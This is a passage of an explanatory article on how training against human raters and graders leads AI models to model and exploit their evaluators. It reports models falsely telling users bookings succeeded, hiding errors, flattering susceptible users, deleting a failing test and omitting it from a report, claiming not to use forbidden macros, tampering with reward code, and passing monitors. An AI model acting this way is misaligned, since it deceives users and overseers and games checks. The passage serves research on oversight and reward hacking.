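A simple calculation shows how such selectivity can increase approval. Suppose susceptible users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of sound advice 40% of the time, while everyone else approves of them 10% and 80% of the time, respectively. If 2% of users are susceptible, a policy that always gives sound advice gets approval 79.2% of the time. Encouraging everyone lowers that to 11.6%, while encouraging only susceptible users raises it to 80.2%. The selective policy gains only one percentage point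 overall but 50 points among susceptible users, so training can strengthen encouragement in their conversations without strengthening it elsewhere.

The selective policy is stronger evidence of modelling the evaluator than uniform flattery would be, because a policy that praises everyone needs no information about who is judging it. The selective policy's replies depended on information that predicted the judge's verdict. The user also supplied the reward here, unlike in the experiments that varied only a user's profile. Changing the description changed the model's information about its evaluator while the request stayed almost the same. This is close to the test that distinguished Carla, who wrote to suit her examiner, from Ana.

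The result still doesn't show that the model thought about approval. The model may have learned associations, such as giving encouragement when a user seems dependent. These would meet the definition of use, because they rely on encoded information about the evaluator, but they wouldn't amount to reward-seeking.

Targeting susceptible users also makes the behaviour hard to find. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of them. With 2% susceptible, the trained model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not differ from the original model's. Adding safety data, even as 75% of the training data, improved test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

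Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected trouble and used language models to play the users. The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn from such feedback, but not how often real users give it. They also point out that paid raters are harder to target, because a model usually has no information about which rater will judge its reply. The exception is when raters write the prompts themselves or talk with the model and reveal something about who they are.

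### Raters who see only part of what happened

In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, a chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give poor feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error, so during training it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Even careful users can be misled this way, because they cannot see the evidence.

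Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a theory of such cases. A rater sees some observations o, such as a log file, and has beliefs B about which course of events s produced them. If G(s) is the true value of a course of events, the rater judges the observations by their apparent value:

apparent value of o = sum over all s of B(s | o) × G(s)

RLHF then trains the policy to produce observations with a high apparent value. Lang and colleagues distinguish two errors: overestimation, the amount by which apparent value exceeds true value, and underestimation, the amount by which it falls short.

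They call one kind of failure deceptive inflation. The policy makes raters overestimate it more than they would overestimate the truly best policy, so it looks better than that policy. Their example is an AI system that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −2 to the user if the error message is visible and −3 if it is hidden, because the user finds out too late. When the log shows no message, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the system hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never attempted the installation, which would be worth 0. The rater therefore values the empty log at 0.2 × (−3) = −0.6. Hiding the error looks better than showing it (−0.6 versus −2), even though it is worse for the user (−3 versus −2).

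Overjustification is the opposite problem. The policy reduces raters' underestimation of its work, but makes the work less valuable to the user. Suppose a successful installation normally leaves no message and is worth 10. The system can produce a long report as proof, but the user dislikes reading it, which lowers the value to 9. Without the report, a rater sees an empty log, thinks there is a 70% chance of success, and values the installation at 7. Training therefore favors the long report, even though the user would be better off without it. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

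Making raters more suspicious would discourage hiding errors. In the example, hiding them stops increasing the reward once the rater thinks an empty log has more than a two-thirds chance of concealing a failure. But suspicious raters would also give lower ratings to real successes that leave an empty log, which increases the reward for needless proof.

Lang and colleagues consider the case where the course of events fully determines what raters see and RLHF has unlimited comparisons. They prove that if the policy that looks best to raters is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best to them, the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The gap between looking best and being best would disappear if raters knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly about it, but raters who knew that much would have little need to observe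 it.

The theory assumes that the policy can affect what raters see only through its actions in the world, though that effect can be large. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) defines an action as interfering if it leaves a person with less information about the situation than another available action would. Putting a robot hand in front of the camera and suppressing an error message both fit this definition.

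### Correcting for what raters believe

If developers knew what a rater believed had happened, they could interpret the feedback correctly. Lang and Forré (2025) illustrate this with the robot hand in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. If a rater approves of a clip because they mistakenly think the hand is holding the ball, ordinary RLHF rewards the hand's actual position in front of the ball. A system given the rater's belief would infer that the rater values holding the ball and reward that instead.

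Lang and colleagues tested this idea in simple simulations of the installation examples, where they knew the rater's beliefs. Ordinary RLHF chose a suboptimal action in all four cases, while the method that accounted for the rater's beliefs found the best action in three. They attribute one of those three to luck, because their theory predicted that the feedback in that case would not be enough to determine the best action.

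Even perfect knowledge of a rater's beliefs may not be enough to infer what the rater values. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the system was set to hide errors. The rater's choices therefore show only how they value the two possibilities on average, not how much they would object to the setting. More feedback based on the same logs would not show how they value each possibility.

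People also don't form beliefs about every detail of what happened. Lang and Forré therefore represent a belief by how strongly a person thinks certain features are present, such as whether the hand is holding the ball. They suggest using the internal representations of large AI models to supply these features. Their work is theoretical, so it gives no evidence yet that the approach works with real raters. The approach would also deliberately add a detailed model of the human to training. That model would help developers interpret mistaken approval, but a policy with access to the same information could use it to win more mistaken approval.

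### Feedback after the consequences

Another approach is to collect feedback after people know how things turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained some shopping assistants on feedback given straight after the conversation, and others on feedback given after the evaluator saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television the customer bought had the required 8K resolution. In both cases, a large language model played the customers and supplied the feedback.

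The method works because it separates feedback from expectations that the assistant can influence. A customer who rates a conversation immediately has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and an assistant can raise that guess by exaggerating. If the simulation of the outcome doesn't use the conversation as evidence about the product, exaggerating can't improve the result. According to Liang and colleagues, this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, because the assistant's words don't affect its errors.

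They then tested both kinds of assistant with 200 people, who had to find a product that met a given requirement. Each participant rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
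| True value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their purchase | 64% | 23% |

True value was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price. The assistants' immediate ratings were almost equal, so a developer who relied on those ratings would have had no reason to choose the assistant that served customers much better.

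*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar result in a shopping test. After RLHF, more than 80% of the model's replies received the top rating, but it also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and technically true but misleading statements.

The human study gives good evidence for hindsight feedback on simple purchases, where a requirement is either met or not and the answer is available soon. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate simulations. Hindsight also helps only if the harm eventually becomes visible. In the vault example, the faked footage would still show a diamond if the evaluator looked at it again later.

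### Independent audits

A developer who can't remove every error from the training signal could still try to catch the resulting mistakes before using the system. In the transport-network example from *Thoughts on Human Models*, the developers first run their system on data for an invented city, then on stranger cases. The designs look reasonable, and the system supports them with measurements and arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant ask whether the developers should now trust it with the real city.

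Their answer depends partly on whether the system models human approval. If it does, some designs may look good because they suit the people checking them. In the 100-answer example, an independent audit would still accept 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Training that exploits the auditors' judgement pushes those rates towards 90% and 55%, so passing the audit becomes weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

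A good model of people would also include their wish not to be fooled, and a system that acted on this wish would not exploit their mistakes. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that people have this wish, but point out that developers would then be relying on the system to have learned it and to act on it, when the audit was supposed to protect them if it hadn't.

Developers can keep some evaluators out of training and use them only to check the trained system. If a held-out evaluator still accepted 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, it would approve 60% of the trained system's answers, against 76% for the original rater. The developer could recognize the problem from that gap, but an evaluator with the same weaknesses as the original rater would also approve 76%. In Wen and colleagues' study, the people who judged the programs had supplied none of the rewards, and the trained model misled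 them anyway. The full set of tests exposed the model's mistakes because it covered inputs that both the training reward and the human testers tended to miss.

Another possible audit is to look inside the model. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that was almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model that other researchers had trained to sabotage programs. The probe did little better than guessing on incorrect programs from Wen and colleagues' own model. Success at finding planted faults may therefore be weak evidence that a method can find faults that arise unintentionally in training.

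Audits can also lose their independence through repeated use. As Kumar and Garrabrant conceded, debugging rejected systems also favours outputs that fool the audit. Suppose 60 of 100 systems are sound, 28 have a flaw the auditors can see and 12 have one they can't. The first audit passes 72 systems, of which 83% are sound. The developers then debug the 28 that failed. Half of the repairs fix the flaw and half only hide it. All 100 systems now pass, but only 74% are sound. Debugging has produced more sound systems but made a pass less informative, and repeating the same audit would not reveal the 26 that are still flawed.

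## Whether trained systems represent their grader and act on it

Most of the experiments so far show only that a model's behaviour fits what its grader rewards. The chatbot that encouraged only susceptible users went further, though it may not have reasoned about approval. Newer studies test whether models take their grader into account and change their behaviour to suit it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of such behaviour. A user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones. A version of o3 from late in training reasons that it should give an even number and replies "4". o3 is an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

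The grader in this example is a program, as are most graders in the research on this question. The results are therefore evidence about whether training creates pressure to model an evaluator, human or not.

### Reasoning about graders during o3's training

In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of how o3's written reasoning, or chain of thought, changed during training. The study introduced the term "metagaming", borrowed from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to decide what to do in it. A model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight outside the scenario in its prompt. For example, a model told to fix some software might reason about whether hidden tests will run afterwards, even though the prompt mentions no checks. This counts as metagaming even if the model is wrong about the checks or hasn't decided whether it is in training, in a test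 or in ordinary use.

The researchers studied a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to improve o3's abilities, before any safety training. They ran saved versions of the model on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Over this stretch, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model had not simply begun to mention alignment tests everywhere. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test.

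A model that writes more has more chances to mention a grader. But in a test that pressures the model to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length.

The incentives in the prompt also affected how often the model reasoned about being evaluated. In one test, the researchers told the model that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. The model reasoned about being evaluated much more often in this test as training went on. The researchers saw no such rise when they told it that a score below the threshold would block deployment. If the model had only picked up a habit of mentioning tests, the rise would probably have appeared in both versions.

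These results are good evidence that the model represented graders late in training, since it could hardly speculate about hidden tests without some information about them. They are weaker evidence that this speculation determined its behaviour. In another test, the model had a reason to give a safety board a false copy of its earlier answers. It reasoned more about oversight and reward as training went on, but its rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it had started.

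Critics have questioned the concept of metagaming. They argue that any capable reader of a contrived prompt will consider where it came from, and that a model that suspects hidden tests in an artificial coding exercise may be right. In their view, the boundary between the scenario and what lies outside it is clear to the researchers who wrote the prompt but not to the model. OpenAI doesn't treat metagaming as harmful in itself, but it is concerned that a model's good behaviour might depend on a belief that someone is checking.

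Later training, which included alignment training, had mixed effects. In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples at the end of the capabilities stretch to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In the test that gave the model a reason to do badly, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

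The improvement in the log test may mean that the model learned to be honest regardless of who is checking, or that it learned to take graders into account without writing about them. OpenAI has not yet been able to tell which.

Written metagaming is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI flagged and manually confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations between its own staff and Codex, a coding tool, and in about 0.03% of sampled assistant turns in ChatGPT. The rates are not comparable because the samples involve different models. Neither rate counts reasoning about graders that the models did not write down.

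### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Setting a rater's beliefs against a user's, as with the chemist and the salted water, would show whose beliefs a policy follows. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, built a measurement on the same principle. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. This definition covers models that pursue approval, whether for its own sake or as a means to something else, but not those that score well out of habit, in line with Turner's objection.

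The measurement has four steps:

1. The researchers choose two ways of writing the same code, neither of which is better. To build a list in the programming language Python, for instance, a programmer can write a loop or a more compact expression called a comprehension.
2. They describe an imaginary world in which the grader rewards comprehensions and another authority, such as users, prefers loops. A language model expands the description into thousands of documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers.
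3. They train one copy of the model on these documents. They train a second copy on documents from the reverse world, where the grader rewards loops and users prefer comprehensions.
4. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each one uses comprehensions.

The result is the grader gap:

grader gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

Here f is the feature being counted, such as comprehensions, G is the grader and D is the opposing authority. R is the share of programs containing the feature among those written by the copy that learned the preferences in brackets. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap means the model follows users' preferences over the grader's. A model that follows neither authority scores zero whatever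 its usual style, because that style affects both copies equally.

When a feature is already very common or very rare, its share has little room to change, so for most comparisons Højmark and colleagues replace each R with its log-odds. In the example, the gap becomes ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.3/0.7), or about 2.2.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is simpler than training on documents, but a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 concluded that a prompt that set a grader against users was a test, and submitted the code that users would prefer. With training on documents, the model sees no such statement during the task. The documents also never describe an AI system acting on the preferences, so the model can't learn the behaviour by imitation.

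The researchers added the opposing authority because of a problem in early trials, which taught the model only one authority's preference. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then trained it on documents in which EU law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and began to use comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose only goal was to serve users might treat a grader's preference as evidence of what users prefer. When the documents put the grader and the users in direct conflict, that inference cannot explain a shift towards the grader's choice.

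### How the gap changed during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3 saved at different points in its capabilities training, again before safety training. They compared four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law about code. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for every combination of three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions.

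Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late versions, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gaps among users, leadership and EU law stayed flat or changed much less. This contrast counts against the explanation that the later version was simply better at absorbing documents, since that would have made it more sensitive to every authority. Højmark and colleagues also considered longer reasoning and several other explanations, and found that none adequately explained the trend.

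The growth was clear in short Python exercises and in a test about keeping promises, but smaller and less certain in two other tests, and the researchers do not know why.

They then repeated the measurement with honesty in place of coding style. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed the two. Each copy then took a test in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool but needed it to finish its task. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

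| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In a second test, the model faced penalties unless it falsified regulatory reports. The pattern was similar, with a small gap for the early version and a large one for the late version.

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it was trained on any documents, so the documents did not teach it to deceive. Their main effect came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which nearly eliminated the deception, even though the copy with this belief also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. The copy that believed the leadership demanded honesty usually lied. In both cases, the late version mostly followed its beliefs about an automated grader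 over its beliefs about OpenAI's leadership.

This is stronger evidence that the model acts on its beliefs than anything in its written reasoning, because the researchers changed the beliefs and observed a change in behaviour. Comparing early and late versions also links the effect to training. But the documents described situations much like the promise test, which probably made the beliefs easier to recall than they would be in an unfamiliar task. The results also come from versions of o3 without safety training, not the model that OpenAI released.

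A model like the late version could be hard to correct, because if developers penalised it for breaking promises, it might learn only that this grader rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which alignment training generalised much less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

### Learned tricks and reasoning about the grader

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues first applied it to models whose training target they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In short Python exercises, the gaps always favoured the authority that version was trained to please. For the version trained to please the grader, for example, the gap between grader and users was 81 points.

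Results for the version trained to please users were less clear. In three of four tests, it sided slightly with the grader over users. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and training reduced that lean but didn't reverse it. The researchers blame the weak training of this version, which is reasonable given that the model did move towards users. But when the training effect is small, the sign of the gap can be misleading about which way training moved the model.

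As a more independent check, Højmark and colleagues tested two models from Redwood Research that they had no part in training. Both models had practised coding tasks scored by unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code works, and had learned to exploit their rewards by changing the tests. In short Python exercises, the average gap in the grader's favour on the use of comprehensions was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that exploited tests. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap was 2 points before the training and 15 after. Redwood's researchers had separately formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to exploit rewards more strongly than Kimi K2.5 did.

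A system can exploit a test without modelling the grader. It could learn to skip any test that looks difficult because skipping such tests had earned reward, which would be a habit like Ana's. If the grader began to penalise skipped tests, the system would keep skipping them until further training weakened the habit. A system that reasons about the grader would stop as soon as it learned of the change. It might also behave well as long as it believed that good behaviour earned the most reward.

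The Redwood models seem to have learned something broader than one specific behavior. They became much more sensitive to what they believed a grader preferred, even though the documents never mentioned changing tests and the measurement concerned a harmless choice of coding style. The effect was far weaker in Kimi K2.5, so its strength can vary under the same kind of training.

An earlier experiment showed that ways of exploiting rewards learned on some tasks can spread to others. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on a series of tasks with exploitable rewards, starting with political flattery and progressing to more serious cheating. In a small share of trials, the model then rewrote the code that computed its own reward, which they had not trained it to do. Training it not to exploit the earlier tasks reduced this tampering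 but did not eliminate it. The behaviour may have spread because the model learned something about how its reward worked, or because it acquired a broader habit of taking shortcuts.

Everyday complaints about coding assistants often look more like habit. Some users report that an assistant keeps overstating how well its work went, even after they say they dislike this. A system adapting to its current evaluator should stop, so one that continues may be repeating behavior that scored well with a grader during training. The same model could reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training and act from habit elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues accordingly treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, not as a trait that it either has or lacks.

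### Weaknesses of the measurement

The method alters the model it is supposed to measure. Each copy was trained on about 20 million tokens (words or parts of words) of invented documents, and this training may have changed more than its beliefs about graders. Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare the copies with the original models on unrelated tasks.

The documents may also be more convincing about some authorities than others. A company's leaders would be unlikely to insist on a strict policy about quotation marks, and a model might disregard the policy for that reason. Højmark and colleagues answer that such differences can bias the gap measured in one version of o3 but cannot explain why the gap grew across versions, since they used the same documents for all of them. That answer is persuasive as long as training did not change how convincing the documents were to each version.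 A late version, after many more graded tasks, might absorb claims about graders more readily than claims about leaders. This doubt applies less to the promise test, because a company's leaders could plausibly demand honesty, and the late version usually lied anyway.

A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably, and in some tasks the copies rarely recalled what they had learned. If a new model shows no gap, it may not be reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs. More capable models might also recognise that the beliefs were implanted and hide the preferences the test was meant to reveal.

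The evidence for a rising trend also comes from one training run in one family of models, tested mostly on short programming tasks. The gap measures only the relative influence of two authorities, so a third influence that the researchers did not test, such as OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, could matter more than either.

### Turning internal activity into text

A model's written reasoning doesn't show everything the model takes into account. On tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts but ended with an action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. Anthropic has therefore looked for information about graders in its models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes each token.

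One of its tools translates activations into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works. It consists of two networks, both built from copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the original activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. If h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction, the error is

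L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

which is the average squared distance between the two. The researchers report the quality of the reconstruction as

1 − L / (average squared distance of h from the mean activation)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The tools in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions carried much but not all of the information in the activations.

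Nothing in this training rewards the verbalizer for writing true statements. Before this training, the researchers taught the verbalizer to write readable text using summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a passage. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it can add plausible inferences that the activation doesn't contain.

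Many of its specific claims are false. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Its claims were more reliable when they described the general theme of a passage rather than details, and when they recurred across several tokens rather than appearing once. But researchers can only check claims about the text the model was reading, so they have no text to check a description against when it refers to what the model believes about a grader.

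The frequency of such descriptions does not directly measure belief either. To study whether models recognise tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test, so sampling more tokens would have raised the count. The researchers recommend using the results only to compare one situation with another.

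Stronger evidence comes from changing the activations. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a rule that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, whereas it always gave an odd one when the rule was absent. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to the reward for even numbers. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in these descriptions, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at one point in the prompt. This made odd answers more common, and a random change of the same kind had less effect.

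In this case, the model's answer depended on an encoding of what its grader rewarded. But small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers, and the result did not seem to hold up when the researchers used Anthropic's public interface. The model had also just read the reward rule, so the experiment shows that it can use information about a grader but does not show that training had taught it what graders like.

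### Grader awareness in Anthropic's models

Anthropic has used the same tool on training transcripts, where no researcher had set up a conflict for the model to resolve. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes two cases in which the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader but the model's own text did not.

In the first case, the model had to complete a task without using macros, which are small scripts that automate steps in a program. The model used them anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. The descriptions of its activations at that line referred to misleading a checker. In the second case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a different test, so the model deleted that test's file and did not mention the deletion in its final report.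 Descriptions at about 10% of the tokens referred to grading, and some of these referred to a possible penalty for the deletion. The prompt had said that most of the reward would come from making the tests pass, so it isn't surprising that the model encoded information about being graded.

Anthropic calls this phenomenon rare and did not test whether it affected the model's behavior. A sparse autoencoder, a second technique that breaks activations down into a large fixed set of features, gave only partial support. In the case of the deleted test, it found a feature related to knowingly breaking rules but none specific to graders. Anthropic suspects the set was too small to include one. That may be right, but the evidence for grader awareness in these two cases still comes from the verbalizer alone.

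Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, an activation monitor detected signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes. These signs appeared even when the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model released in June, describes probes run on every transcript during most of the model's post-training. Anthropic then used the verbalizer to examine the transcripts that looked most concerning. In one, the model was working in a folder whose history contained the finished solution to its task, and it used the solution, which nothing forbade. In its written reasoning, the model recognised that the task was graded but presented its choices as ordinary engineering, and it didn't mention the solution in its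 final report. The verbalizer's description of its activations referred to reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice and not just like matching the grader. Anthropic cautions that such descriptions show only that the model associates its situation with certain concepts, not that it is reasoning about them or acting on them.

The card distinguishes two kinds of grader awareness. Nominal awareness is a passive belief that something will grade the work. In exploitative awareness, the model appears to act deliberately to satisfy the grader it presumes exists. Most of the awareness Anthropic found was nominal. Nominal awareness requires less knowledge than the student Bashir had, because a model can expect a grade without knowing what would earn a good one, while Bashir knew his examiner's tastes but ignored them. Exploitative awareness is closer to the case of Carla, who used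 what she knew.

Both kinds were considerably more common in coding tasks with a high risk of grader exploitation than in low-risk ones. In the high-risk tasks, probes also gave higher readings on the transcripts where the verbalizer had found grader awareness, so the finding does not rest on the verbalizer alone. Grader awareness increased during training, as metagaming had in o3. Anthropic's evidence comes from its own model and a different kind of measurement, which makes it less likely that the rise in o3 was peculiar to one training run.

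Anthropic also tested whether the awareness affected behaviour. In the high-risk coding tasks, it suppressed the internal patterns associated with graders while the model worked. Three behaviours that the graders seemed to encourage became less common, and the model earned less reward. So the model's behaviour depended partly on its representation of a grader, this time in tasks from its actual training. But the three behaviours were mostly habits of style and presentation, and suppressing the patterns did not cause an egregious increase in misconduct.

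The same patterns were less active in ordinary use than in the training tasks. Anthropic then tried making the training tasks look more like ordinary use. Some of the coding behaviours changed significantly, but grader awareness fell only modestly at most. Something other than grader awareness must therefore also have been sustaining those behaviours.

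## Replacing human raters with AI judges and written principles

Developers now get many of their training scores from another AI model instead of from people. An AI judge doesn't get tired or benefit from flattery, so using one should reduce the pressure to model the evaluator if that pressure comes from human weaknesses. But if any evaluator whose mistakes follow a pattern creates this pressure, policies will learn to suit the AI judge instead.

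### How written principles become a training score

The best-known early version is *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in which Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without collecting any human judgements of harm. The researchers wrote a "constitution" of 16 principles, chosen ad hoc for research, and suggested that a wider group of people should write the principles in future.

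Training had two stages. In the first, an assistant that already followed instructions replied to prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. It then criticised each reply using a randomly chosen principle and rewrote the reply. The researchers trained a language model to imitate the rewritten replies.

The second stage was ordinary RLHF, except that a language model took the rater's place. The researchers gave it a conversation, two possible replies labelled A and B, and one principle. Under one principle, the model had to choose the less harmful reply, the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The probabilities it assigned to the two letters, such as 70% for A and 30% for B, became the target for the reward model, in place of a person's all-or-nothing choice. The reward model learned from about 183,000 such comparisons and about 135,000 human comparisons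 of helpfulness.

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that explains the reasons behind its principles. AI now helps write the principles as well as apply them. The document lists "several Claude models" as authors alongside named staff. Claude also uses it to write training conversations and rank possible replies, and Anthropic can use both to train later models.

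Other developers use a separate rubric for each prompt. Doctors wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a medical test, but language models now write many others. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual scoring rule. The judge reads the prompt, the reply and the rubric, and marks each criterion as met or not met. Criteria for desirable features have positive weights and criteria for undesirable ones have negative weights. Ignoring the signs of the weights, the score is

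R = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) / (sum of all weights)

A rubric for the question about salted pasta water might give 3 points for explaining the effect on the boiling point, 2 for suggesting an amount of salt, and −5 for endorsing the myth. A reply that suggests an amount and endorses the myth scores 2/10, or 0.2. If the judge overlooks the endorsement, the same reply scores 0.7.

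Many developers turn these scores into training with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes several replies to one prompt, and each reply's score r becomes an advantage:

advantage = (r − average score in the group) / (standard deviation of the scores in the group)

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose two of eight replies endorse the myth and score 0.75, while the six corrections score 0.5. The endorsements get an advantage of about 1.6 and the corrections about −0.5. The advantages would be the same if the endorsements scored only 0.51, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the gap's size. So when nothing else separates the replies, a judge's slight but consistent preference affects training as much as a strong one.

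### Why an AI judge might lower the pressure

Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy to raters' preferences, not to a failure of the reward model to learn them. They say this supports using feedback from explicit rules or other models, which could avoid passing on raters' biases. They also expected rater bias to be strongest when raters had written the prompt themselves, which is never the case with an AI judge.

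Written principles are easier to inspect and correct than a large set of human choices. Bai and colleagues point out that nobody can feasibly read tens of thousands of comparisons and work out what they collectively reward. Their earlier assistant often refused to discuss sensitive topics because crowd workers had rewarded evasive replies. The assistant trained on principles was almost never evasive, and crowd workers preferred it to assistants trained on the older human judgements of harm.

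Anthropic had collected those older judgements by simply asking workers to pick the more harmless reply. For the new tests, it told workers to prefer a reply that explained the model's objections over an equally harmless evasive one. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better instructions, which human raters could also have followed.

### The human influence on AI judges

Predicting an AI judge can still mean predicting people. The judge was trained on human writing, and to apply the principle about a wise and friendly person, it has to predict what such a person would say. Under Kumar and Garrabrant's broad definition, this judge would be a human model, though of someone more thoughtful than a hurried contractor. Bai and colleagues also tested a judge that reasoned before choosing, and for this they used an assistant already trained with RLHF.

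Developers also tune judges to agree with people. In a case described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a judge's prompt until it matched human labels 80% of the time on a subset of 15 software directories. On the full set of 54 repositories, the same prompt matched them only 51.9% of the time. Such tuning can leave a judge with some of its raters' mistakes and new ones of its own.

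Whether an AI judge inherits a human error depends on what people have written. The myth about salt appears in plenty of texts, but so does the correct chemistry, and a judge trained on both may be more accurate on this point than the average rater. The judge will probably repeat a mistake that nobody has corrected in writing. In Cotra's example of the Catholic Church in the 1400s, a judge trained on the Church's library would have marked down the claim that the Earth goes round the Sun.

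An evaluator's judgments also depend on the pretrained model it is built from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on two families of open language models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. One developer had used the same human comparisons to train a reward model on each family. When the prompt asked for one word naming the greatest thing ever, the Llama version gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to variations of "Love".

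Across all ten, the Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma versions did, and the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships higher. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the underlying language models before any preference training, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data. Even an evaluator fitted to raters' choices can therefore have preferences that the raters did not supply, so a policy that predicted the raters perfectly would miss some of the available reward.

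### Biases that a policy can learn

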